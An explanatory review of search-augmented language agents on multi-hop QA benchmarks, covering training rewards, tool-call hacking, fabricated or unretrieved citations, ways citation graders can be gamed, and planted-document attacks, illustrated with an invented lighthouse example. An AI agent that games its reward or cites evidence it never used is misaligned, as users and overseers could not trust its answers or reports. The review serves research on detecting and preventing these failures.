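# How search-augmented language agents exploit, and are exploited through, retrieval and citations on question-answering benchmarks

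## Search agents, multi-hop questions and three kinds of exploit

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, calling a search tool and reading the results before it answers. Search gives the model access to newer and rarer facts than those it learned in training, and lets it cite the pages that state them. Researchers compare search agents on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with reference answers.

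A search agent can give a correct answer with a citation without having researched the question well. It may answer from what it learned in training and run searches that make no difference to the answer. It may also cite a passage it never read, or find the benchmark's own answers on the web. Outsiders can plant documents where the agent's searches are likely to find them, in order to change its answer or its citations.

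Much of the research uses multi-hop questions, whose answers require joining facts from two or more documents. Each joining step is a hop. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that one search based on the wording of such a question is not enough. The second query has to include a name that the agent learns only by reading the first passage.

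### The loop and the record it leaves

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop. The instructions tell the model to reason between one pair of markers each time it receives new information, and to write a query between a second pair if it lacks a fact. When the model writes the closing query marker, the surrounding program halts it, sends the query to a search engine and adds the top results to the text. The model then continues writing from there. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between the answer markers or reaches its action limit. If it stops with neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to think again.

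The number of searches per question varies a good deal. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) allowed four, and its trained agents used between one and three on average. On a much harder benchmark, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 20 from OpenAI's GPT-5. Some agents have more tools. The agent trained in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) can search for pages, open one and look for a keyword inside it. Its final response gives an explanation, citations and a short answer.

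A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the reasoning, searches, retrieved passages, final answer and citations. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation for trajectories that makes several exploits easy to define. D is the whole collection of passages, each with its own identifier. E is the set of passages that the searches returned, and C is the set that the final answer cites. If C contains a passage that is in D but not in E, the agent has made an unretrieved citation, meaning that it cited a real passage that no search returned. If C contains an identifier that is not in D, the citation is fabricated.

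A program can compare two lists to check that every member of C is also in E, which proves that the cited passages were retrieved. But Liu and colleagues stress that this check does not establish that a cited passage supports the answer.

### A worked example

An invented example is the question "In which town did the designer of the Velmora Lighthouse die?", with the reference answer Osmere. Five short passages, also invented, are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

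| Passage | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ines Tarrow designed the Velmora Lighthouse, which opened in 1911. | Supports the answer: names the designer |
| P2 | The engineer Ines Tarrow died in Osmere in 1934. | Supports the answer: names the town |
| P3 | The Velmora ferry crosses the strait six times a day in summer. | Irrelevant, but a search returns it |
| P4 | The museum in Osmere owns a large collection of lighthouse drawings. | Real, but no search returns it |
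| P5 | New records show that Ines Tarrow, designer of the Velmora Lighthouse, died in Dunhallow. | False; an outsider planted it |

In a collection that does not yet contain P5, an agent doing the job properly first searches for the designer of the lighthouse and gets P1 and P3. It learns Tarrow's name from P1, searches for her death and gets P2. It answers "Osmere" and cites P1 and P2. So E = {P1, P2, P3} and C = {P1, P2}, and the citations pass the proof of retrieval.

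If the agent cites P1 and P4 instead, the answer is still right, but P4 is an unretrieved citation and gives no information about where Tarrow died. It looks relevant because it mentions both Osmere and lighthouses. Citing P1 and P3 is a different fault. Both passages are in E, so they pass proof of retrieval, but P3 is a ferry timetable and isn't evidence of where Tarrow died.

If the outsider adds P5 to the collection, the second search returns both P2 and P5, and the agent has to choose between two towns.

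### Four benchmarks

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions written by crowd workers. Each worker saw a pair of related Wikipedia passages, had to write a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that support the answer. In one version of the test, each question comes with ten paragraphs, eight of them distractors. In the other, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article.

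In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a program to generate 192,606 questions for 2WikiMultiHopQA. They filled templates with facts from Wikidata, a database of structured statements, and checked those facts against Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, and labels mark the supporting sentences and the chain of facts that leads to the answer.

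Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* by chaining single-hop questions from five existing Wikipedia-based datasets. They chose links that block the shortcuts models had used to answer earlier multi-hop questions without combining the facts. Crowd workers then rewrote each chain as one natural question. The dataset has 24,814 answerable questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs in which the supporting ones are marked.

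BrowseComp is harder and more open. Its 1,266 questions have short answers, which agents look for on the live web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the questions, and BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. The benchmark does not list the pages that support its answers.

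Chen and colleagues supplied that missing part in BrowseComp-Plus. They had OpenAI's o3 propose supporting pages, and 14 student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking them and looking for replacements. The researchers kept 830 of the questions and built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which mixes verified evidence with pages that only look relevant. Because the collection is fixed, they could measure how much the search tool affects accuracy. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a search tool that matches keywords and 70.1% with one that matches by meaning.

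Other fixed versions of BrowseComp have since appeared. *CORE* (November 2026) used three of them in its experiments, with collections of about 100,000 web documents, 6 million Wikipedia articles and 553 million web documents. A fixed collection makes citations easier to study because D is a known list, so a researcher can tell an unretrieved citation from a fabricated one. No such list exists for the live web, where pages change and disappear.

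The three Wikipedia benchmarks are older than the current search agents, and researchers now usually discard the small bundle of paragraphs and let the agent search a local copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that a widely used 2018 copy is missing 295,331 of the three benchmarks' supporting documents. If an agent correctly answers a question whose supporting documents are missing, it has not done so from the annotated evidence.

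### How training rewards an answer

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Jin and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The rest of the trajectory didn't affect the reward, so an agent that followed P1 to P2 and an agent that made one pointless search and guessed "Osmere" would both receive 1.

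Studies differ on whether "exact match" means that the answer must equal the reference or only contain it. Jayadas and colleagues require equality, after tidying up punctuation and the like, and report containment as a separate, more lenient score. Another common measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the agent answers "Osmere harbour", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues used an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the agent's answer agrees with the reference.

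Many rewards contain further terms.

- **Format.** In *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the reward is the F1 score multiplied by 1 if the output has the required structure and by 0 otherwise.
- **Citations.** *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns agents that write long reports, has a format term worth up to 1. Of this, 0.2 depends on the report containing inline citations. The term does not depend on what they cite.
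- **Searching.** The same format term includes 0.1 for making at least one valid tool call, and a separate term rises with the number of calls until it levels off at six. The reward that Liu and colleagues examined has the opposite slope: it subtracts a little for tool use.

Terms like these can raise the reward without making more answers correct. Jayadas and colleagues tested one on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Of the three reward versions they compared, one gave 0.1 to any well-formed answer that shared no words with the reference. In their longest set of runs, this version reached the highest training reward (0.358, against 0.314 for F1 alone) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches (20.5%, against 21.9%). The gap in accuracy is small, but the training reward no longer indicated which agent answered better.

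The citation term in a reward can depend on more than whether a citation is present. Zhang and colleagues break each training question into separate facts, and an LLM judge checks whether the pages the agent cites support each fact and whether the facts connect to the answer. This score makes up 30% of the reward, and an attempt can earn it only if the final answer is correct.

Most of these studies turn rewards into learning with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent makes several attempts at the same question, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group:

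advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the agent attempts the lighthouse question five times and answers "Osmere" twice, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, leaving out the retrieved passages, which the model did not write. If all five attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the agent learns nothing from that question.

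Jin and colleagues' method assigns a single advantage to everything the model wrote in one attempt. If the model read P2 in one of the two correct attempts and guessed in the other, both attempts receive an advantage of +1.22, and so does the pointless search in the attempt where it guessed.

Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in practice. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had supporting documents missing from the collection. The agent trained with the answer-only reward still got 1,697 of these right at least once. For 831 of them, every attempt in the group was right, so comparing the attempts gave no training signal. The other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong answers and so did affect the agent's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of the right answers came from memory, but they can't be sure in any individual case because another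 passage may have stated the same fact.

Adding the missing documents to the collection raised the exact-match scores of agents trained on it by 2 to 6 points. Dropping the affected questions from training made the results from the two collections nearly equal. Those questions therefore caused the lower scores, but the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from rewarding guesses and how much from losing a third of the usable training material.

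It is less clear whether a richer reward solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that their larger agent, with room for 128,000 tokens (word fragments), answered 24.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly after training with the citation term, compared with 18.9% after training on answers alone. But Zhao and colleagues compared the answer-only reward with three methods that give credit to individual steps, and found the answer-only reward best on average in three of five settings. None of those three methods scores citations, so the two results do not contradict each other. They do suggest that each extra reward term needs its own evidence that it helps.

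### Three kinds of exploit

**An agent games its own score.** *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, which it calls tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward by making well-formed searches and giving correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on the search results. One symptom is that the agent settles into the same narrow pattern of calls whatever the question. Another is that its answer stays the same when someone changes the content of the retrieved passages.

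This behaviour arises from training, not from an attack, so there is no attack success rate to measure. Researchers instead run the agent on fresh questions and count how often the behaviour occurs. If 12 of an agent's 200 trajectories cite a passage outside E, as in the version of the example that cites P4, then 6% of its trajectories contain unretrieved citations.

**An outsider plants documents.** Here an attacker has a goal, so we can measure an attack success rate, which is the share of eligible cases in which the attack reaches that goal. In the example, the outsider adds P5 to get the agent to give the target answer, "Dunhallow". If the agent reads both P2 and P5 and answers Osmere instead, the attack has failed, even though P5 got into E.

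Another study might instead count any wrong answer as a success, or any answer that cites P5, or any appearance of P5 in the search results. The choice of which questions to count matters just as much. Imagine 100 questions, with one planted passage for each. Without the attack, the agent answers 60 of them correctly. With the attack, its searches return the planted passage for 50 questions, and it gives the target answer for 24 of those. It answered 18 of those 24 correctly without the attack. The same experiment therefore gives an attack success rate of 24% of all questions, 30% of the questions the agent answered correctly without the attack (18 of 60), or 48% of the questions where it retrieved the planted passage (24 of 50).

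**An auditor edits a saved trajectory.** The target is the scorer, and no agent runs. Liu and colleagues take a trajectory from a log, introduce one fault and compute the reward for both versions. The attack succeeds if the edited version scores at least as high as the original. Ties count because a scorer that rewards both versions equally gives an agent no reason to avoid the fault.

In the example, the auditor starts from the good trajectory, keeps the searches and answer, and changes the citations from {P1, P2} to {P1, P4}. An answer-only reward gives both versions 1, so the attack succeeds. If the reward also subtracts 0.5 for any citation outside E, the original still scores 1 but the edited version scores 0.5, so the attack fails. A trajectory is eligible only if the edit adds a new fault, so one that already cited P4 would not count.

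An audit's success rate describes the scorer, and an agent trained with that scorer may never exploit the fault. The reward that Liu and colleagues audited scored some trajectories with an unretrieved citation at least as high as the originals. Yet the agent they trained on that reward produced no such citation in 3,840 fresh trajectories. GRPO compares only attempts that the agent makes, so a weakness in the scorer has no effect on training until an attempt exploits it.

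## Searches whose results the agent does not use

Ma and colleagues trace tool-call hacking, in which an agent's reasoning does not depend on its search results, to the usual training reward. They write that reward as

R = λ·R_format + (1 − λ)·R_answer

R_format checks that the output has the required structure, including well-formed tool calls. R_answer scores the final answer, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Neither term depends on what the agent does with the retrieved text. If λ is 0.2, an attempt that makes a well-formed search call, ignores the results and answers "Osmere" from memory earns 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, the same as the attempt that read P1 and P2.

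This failure is easier to spot when the tool is a calculator or a code interpreter. Their output usually goes straight into the answer, so a wrong value or an error message is visible. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the model's reading of it, and the model may already know the fact. The trajectory can therefore contain a sensible query, a passage that states the answer, and a correct final answer even if the passage made no difference. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which concerns agents that take actions such as issuing refunds, likewise points out that records show what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on. To find that out, a researcher has to change the retrieved text and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

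### Two signs

The first sign is that the agent settles on very few tools. Ma and colleagues track this with normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log K

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally often and 0 if it uses only one. H fell steadily during the training of DeepResearcher, an earlier agent whose reward has only the format and answer terms. For the agent trained with Proof-of-Use, the paper's own method, H swung widely at first and then settled at an intermediate value.

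DeepResearcher+ is a version of DeepResearcher retrained with a larger set of tools. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. If the other 2.2% went to a single third tool, the normalized entropy of its tool use (H) would be about 0.22. The web search tool returns only titles, URLs and short snippets, so an agent that hardly ever opens a page has little evidence to read.

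Low entropy alone is weak evidence that an agent does not use its search results, because an agent could send every query to one good search engine and read the results carefully. Search-R1 has only one tool, so log K is zero and H is undefined.

A second, more direct sign is that the agent carries on as before when someone alters the retrieved text. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of search results with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across questions, but they give only one shortened example and don't report how often it occurred.

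*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching, replaced the fact in the retrieved text that gave the answer, and measured how often the agent's answer stayed the same. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this happened in 5.8% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the paper's version of Search-R1's reward, which scores correctness and adds a bonus for answering without a search. The rate was 8.5% when the same model was only prompted to search, without training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 5.0% with training and 7.9% without. Answers that ignored the altered fact were therefore uncommon, and training that rewarded correct answers made them slightly rarer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that such training steadily makes an agent rely less on the evidence it retrieves.

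Small models remember fewer facts, so they can rely less on memory. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 systems by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote a new document for each query. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system answered at least 10% correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, where memory helps much less, the systems got almost no answers right. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that agents may also search mainly to confirm an answer they already remember.

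An agent can use search results well without changing its answer, for example by reading a false passage, recognising the error and keeping its own correct answer. Rousseau and colleagues therefore say that a model that answers correctly despite false evidence may be robust or may have seen the benchmark in training. Ma and colleagues' blanked text avoids this ambiguity. It contains no information to accept or reject, so an agent that reports finding some there is wrong.

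### How Proof-of-Use scores an attempt

Proof-of-Use makes the agent declare which results it is using, then tests whether the declaration depends on the content of those results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on trajectories that GPT-5 generated in the required format, then trained it with GRPO.

Every retrieved item comes with an identifier. From the second step on, the agent must begin its reasoning by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the latest results help. If the answer is "yes", it cites the items that help; otherwise it cites nothing.

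The citation reward for a step is +1 if the markers are well formed, the citations fit the verdict and every cited identifier is in the search results, and −1 otherwise. The program averages this reward over all steps from the second onwards, and gives 0 to an agent that answers without searching. The reward checks only that the agent retrieved what it cites, so an agent that says "yes" and cites an irrelevant result, such as the ferry timetable in P3, still earns +1 for that step.

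The evidence-swap reward tests the verdict. The model assigns probability q to "yes" when it sees the real results, and q′ after the program changes them.

- If the verdict was "yes", the program replaces the text of the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is q − q′, so the agent gains if its confidence falls.
- If the verdict was "no", the program picks one returned item and replaces its text with a snippet that a language model has written to look relevant to the query. The snippet need not be true. The reward is q′ − q, so the agent gains if its confidence rises.

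In each attempt in the main experiments, the program picks one step at random from those with a citation reward of +1 and tests it.

**The answer reward** combines two scores from LLM judges. One measures how well the cited items support the final answer, a kind of citation reward that has weaknesses of its own. The other measures whether the answer is correct:

R_a = α·support + (1 − α)·correctness, where α = σ(κ(τ − c̄))

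Here c̄ is a running average of the agent's correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weights shift. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. While the agent is often wrong, α is high and support counts for more than correctness. The two scores count equally at c̄ = τ, and correctness counts for more once c̄ exceeds τ. Ma and colleagues chose this order because correct answers are rare early in training, whereas the agent can improve its support score from the start.

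The total is the mean of the three rewards, or −1 if the attempt breaks the basic format.

In the lighthouse example, the first search returns P1 and P3. The agent says "yes" and cites P1, which earns a citation reward of +1. Suppose that q is 0.90, and that it drops to 0.30 when the program replaces P1 with text about something else. The swap reward for this step is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A second agent makes the same declaration out of habit, and its confidence drops only to 0.88, so its swap reward is 0.02. If both go on to cite P2 and answer "Osmere" with full marks for support and correctness, their totals are:

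| | Verdict depends on P1 | Verdict is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence-swap reward | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Answer reward | 1 | 1 |
| Total (mean) | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The usual reward would give both attempts 1.

The swap tests only the agent's verdict, and no part of the reward changes a passage and then checks whether the final answer changes. An agent could therefore read P1 and P2 closely enough to judge them useful, then answer from memory. The support score would not detect this, since P2 supports "Osmere" regardless of where the agent got that answer.

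### What the accuracy results show

Ma and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, then tested on 512 questions from each and on other benchmarks, including MuSiQue. The table gives F1 and LLM-judge scores, both out of 100. "Fine-tuned only" is the Proof-of-Use model before reinforcement learning.

| Agent | HotpotQA F1 / judge | 2Wiki F1 / judge | MuSiQue F1 / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
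| Search-R1, from a base model | **55.9** / 63.0 | 44.6 / 47.9 | 26.7 / 27.5 |
| Search-R1, from an instruction-tuned model | 45.7 / 52.5 | 43.4 / 48.8 | 26.5 / 28.3 |
| DeepResearcher | 52.8 / 64.3 | 59.7 / 66.6 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 50.3 / 61.7 | 61.2 / 67.4 | 23.0 / 26.5 |
| Fine-tuned only | 42.2 / 45.5 | 37.6 / 41.9 | 11.2 / 12.4 |
| Proof-of-Use | 54.9 / **67.2** | **68.3** / **78.0** | **29.0** / **34.1** |

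The clearest gain is on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Proof-of-Use leads DeepResearcher+ by 7.1 F1 points with the same tools. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 from a base model scores one F1 point higher than Proof-of-Use, but with 512 questions a gap that small could easily be chance. DeepResearcher also has a higher F1 than Proof-of-Use on two of the other four benchmarks, TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Proof-of-Use compares better with the other agents on judge scores than on F1, perhaps because its training reward also included a judge's score for correctness.

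These gains are only indirect evidence that tool-call hacking fell. Proof-of-Use differs from DeepResearcher+ in its starting trajectories, output format and several reward terms, any of which could raise accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, which suggests that the swap reward helps. But they did not report how often each agent's answers stay the same when the evidence changes, which would measure tool-call hacking directly.

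Agents with similar accuracy can score very differently on how well they use search results. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2025) used an LLM judge to decide whether each block of reasoning made proper use of the results just before it. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of mostly single-hop questions, Search-R1 had 48.0% exact matches and scored 0.685 for using the results. DeSA, another trained agent, had 46.8% exact matches but scored only 0.255. The judge sees only written reasoning, so an agent that writes little of it may score low even if it reads the evidence.

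### Rewards for finding evidence and rewards for using it

Several methods from 2026 also add evidence to the reward, but many of them reward the agent for finding evidence rather than using it. Under those methods, an agent that retrieves P2 and ignores it still earns the reward for finding evidence, even though it is hacking its tool calls.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 training questions with a list of the passages that each step needs. When a search returns passages that complete a new step, their method gives extra credit to the words of that query. Average F1 over seven benchmarks rose from 51.25 to 54.34. On 1,200 separate questions, the agent retrieved the evidence for an average of 32.0% of the required steps, up from 27.5%. However, among questions with the same share of evidence found, the new agent did not consistently answer better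 than the old one. They conclude that the method mainly helps the agent find evidence, with less sign that it helps the agent use that evidence.

*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. In the correct attempts it examined, 83.5% of steps produced none of the target evidence, yet GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. The method checks which cited pages support the required facts and traces each of those pages to the step that first returned it. It then multiplies that step's advantage by 1 + c if the attempt did better than its group and by 1 − c if it did worse, where c is at most 0.10. In the lighthouse attempts with advantages of +1.22 and −0.82, a step with the maximum credit would move to +1.35 and −0.73 respectively. A useful search in a failed attempt therefore receives a smaller penalty, but never a bonus. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.9%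 on BrowseComp and from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart. These accuracy gains again do not show whether the answers depend more on the evidence.

A reward for finding evidence can also prevent the opposite failure, in which an agent stops searching. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) call this retrieval collapse in *Can David Beat Goliath?*. They trained small agents with only 144 attempts per update. Because few of these attempts found any evidence, the agents learned to answer from memory. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with one existing method made no searches. Han and colleagues rewarded the share of supporting documents found, added four expert trajectories early in training and let the agent resume promising partial attempts. Their agent made 3.13 searches per question and reached 22.6% exact matches, against 11.9% for the best alternative on the same budget. Counting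 searches reveals retrieval collapse but can miss an agent that hacks its tool calls, because that agent's count can be normal.

Cheng and colleagues' Search-G1 rewards use more directly. For a correct answer that followed a search, the bonus is proportional to

g = d × (1 − b)

where d estimates whether the answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text, and b estimates whether the model could have answered without searching. The bonus is therefore large only when the agent needed to search and relied on what it found. A correct answer without a search earns a bonus that rises with b, and more than one search incurs a small penalty. Two small predictors estimate d and b from the model's internal activations. Cheng and colleagues refit them every 25 updates because they go stale as the agent changes.

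At 3 billion parameters, a version of Search-R1 kept 5.8% of its correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA when the key fact was changed, while Search-G1 kept 3.1%. Search-G1 also had more exact matches (36.8% versus 26.7%) and made fewer searches per question (2.81 versus 3.40).

They then removed the bonus for relying on evidence and kept the rest of the reward. The exact-match rate fell only slightly, to 35.4%, but a combined score for responding properly to altered evidence fell from 0.972 to 0.797. Most of the accuracy gain thus came from other parts of the method, so accuracy alone would have made the bonus seem to matter little.

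### Does relying on evidence make an agent easier to mislead?

The "no" half of the evidence-swap reward can reward the agent for becoming more confident in "yes" after reading a false claim. Suppose the agent's second search returns only P3, the ferry timetable, and the agent rightly says "no". The program may then replace P3 with a snippet that makes the same false claim as P5, the planted document: that Ines Tarrow died in Dunhallow. If the agent's confidence in "yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.80, it earns 0.70.

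This training may plausibly make an agent more receptive to planted documents, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. There are also reasons to doubt it. The reward concerns whether a passage would help, and P5 would help if it were true, so the agent could call it relevant and still reject it after comparing it with P2. The program also uses the altered text only to recompute the verdict, so the agent never writes an answer from it and never earns reward for answering "Dunhallow". But this also means the agent never learns that the snippet was false.

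The closest experiment is by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*. Their reward compares how likely the agent's next reasoning and query are when it can see the latest results and when the program hides them. A bigger difference earns more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with this reward, with an answer reward, and with both:

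| Training reward | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Evidence use only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

Rewarding sensitivity to evidence alone made the agent more responsive to material that should not have affected it. Adding the answer reward removed the problem, and the 3-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern. Proof-of-Use also includes an answer reward, which is somewhat reassuring. Ma and colleagues also found that adding a tool that was useless for the task lowered their agent's score on the biomedical benchmark BioASQ only from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

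But both experiments used irrelevant material, whereas a planted document is relevant and false. Rousseau and colleagues found that some agents do much worse with relevant but false documents than with irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an agent trained to write long answers with citations, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59.1% when every document was relevant but false. An answer reward can teach an agent to distrust false passages only if its training searches return such passages and believing them leads to wrong answers.

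Measures of evidence use have the same difficulty. Cheng and colleagues count it as a success when an agent drops a correct answer because someone has replaced the key fact, but an attacker who plants a document wants the same change. Researchers could test this directly by training two agents, one with the "no" half of the swap reward and one without it, and comparing how often each gives the attacker's target answer when its searches return both planted and true documents.

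## Citations that satisfy a grader without supporting the answer

Many rewards and benchmarks grade citations because anyone can compare a citation with the claim beside it, while it is hard to observe whether an agent relied on a passage. A good citation points to a source that exists, that the agent retrieved, and that supports the claim. Most checks test only some of these conditions, so an agent can score well with bad citations.

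### Four faults and the checks that find them

In the lighthouse example, P1 and P2 together support the answer "Osmere". The table lists four ways an answer can cite something else and still look well sourced.

| Fault | Example | Checks that catch it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | P9, which does not exist | Looking up the identifier; proof of retrieval | Checking only that the answer contains a citation |
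| Unretrieved citation | P4, or P2 if no search returned it | Proof of retrieval | Looking up the identifier; a judge of support, if the passage happens to be right |
| Irrelevant citation | P3, the ferry timetable | A judge that compares the passage with the claim | Looking up the identifier; proof of retrieval |
| Over-citation | Every passage the searches returned | Measuring what share of the cited passages is relevant | Proof of retrieval; a judge that reads all the cited passages together |

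A judge that checks whether a cited passage supports the answer can accept a citation the agent never retrieved. If an agent guesses the identifier P2, the judge will find that the passage does state where Tarrow died. Detecting the guess requires checking the citation against the agent's search results.

Fabricated citations are easy to detect when sources must come from a fixed collection, but much harder to detect otherwise. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, checked 40,840 citations written by language models against five databases of papers and court opinions. The results matched blind human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because a real source may be missing from every database.

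Developers can also prevent fabricated citations by limiting what an agent may cite. In *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a scientific passage with its citation removed and has to find the cited paper. It can choose only from papers its searches returned, so it cannot invent one. It picked the cited paper only 59.8% of the time, although some of its other choices may also have supported the passage.

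### A reward for support, relevance and valid identifiers

To train the DR Tulu agent, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used a citation reward that divides each report into claims and has an LLM judge give every claim two scores:

- Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not.
- Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it is not.

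A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1. Its recall is 0 if the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 otherwise. The program combines the two scores into F1 and averages it over all the claims. A format term then adds credit for the share of cited identifiers that resolve, meaning that they match a stored snippet:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that resolve

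Suppose an agent's searches return ten passages, of which only P1 and P2 bear on the answer. Its report makes one claim: "Ines Tarrow, who designed the Velmora Lighthouse, died in Osmere." The reward depends on the citations as follows.

| Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 | Identifiers that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
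| P9, which does not exist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3, the ferry timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All ten passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The ferry timetable receives a score of 0.4 even though it doesn't support the claim. An agent that has found no evidence therefore scores higher by citing a useless passage than by leaving the claim uncited.

Citing all ten passages earns full marks because the judge scores them as a single block of text, which contains something relevant. If the judge scored each passage separately, only two of the ten would be relevant, so precision would be 0.2. With a recall of 1, F1 would be 0.33 and the reward 0.6. A reward described as measuring "precision" therefore may not discourage over-citation.

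Filler can also raise the score, since a sentence that needs no citation has an F1 of 1. If the agent cites the ferry timetable and adds three sentences such as "This question has several parts", average F1 rises from 0 to 0.75 and the reward from 0.4 to 0.85. The formula implies this increase, but agents may not learn to add filler, and other reward terms may penalise it.

*DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and also has the judge read the cited passages together. Its format term is more elaborate:

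format term = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet, and m is the share of cited claims that are more than a few words or symbols. The score d measures how evenly the citations spread through the report, and n rises with the number of different valid citations, reaching 1 at six. Valid but useless citations therefore score between about 0.29 and 0.40. Because the citation reward is a fifth of the total reward, these citations add 0.06 to 0.08 to the total. Going from one valid citation to six adds only about 0.013 through n, but the precision score does nothing to offset this small incentive to cite more.

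An agent can also raise its score by copying the source. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to parts of the snippet, and a copied sentence always meets that standard. Shao and colleagues note that verbatim copying can maximise citation precision, and they try to prevent it with grading criteria that change during training. A language model compares several responses to the same question and writes new criteria, including penalties for bad behaviours it detects. The program drops any criterion on which all the responses score the same, so a penalty for copying would disappear if every response copied. They demonstrated these penalties on stray Python code in responses, so it is less clear how well the penalties stop copying.

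Despite these weaknesses, both agents got better at citing relevant sources after reinforcement learning. On ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, *DEEPRUBRIC* reports that citation precision rose from 65.3 to 88.6 for DR Tulu and from 83.9 to 91.5 for the paper's own agent. These gains are weaker evidence against over-citation if the benchmark's grader also overlooks surplus passages.

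### A penalty for surplus citations

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, penalise over-citation directly. They train a 7-billion-parameter agent that may reply "not enough information", and use an LLM judge to grade its citations in two ways. Coverage is the share of the required facts that the citations contain. Redundancy depends on the share of citations that are irrelevant or repeat another citation:

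| Share of surplus citations | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Below about 25% | 0.25 |
| About 25% to 50% | 0.5 |
| Above about 50% | 1 |

An agent that cites ten passages when two are relevant has a surplus of 80%, so it receives the maximum penalty.

In training, the size of this penalty depends on the rest of the group. The program standardises each score separately, as GRPO does with the whole reward, and then combines them:

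advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

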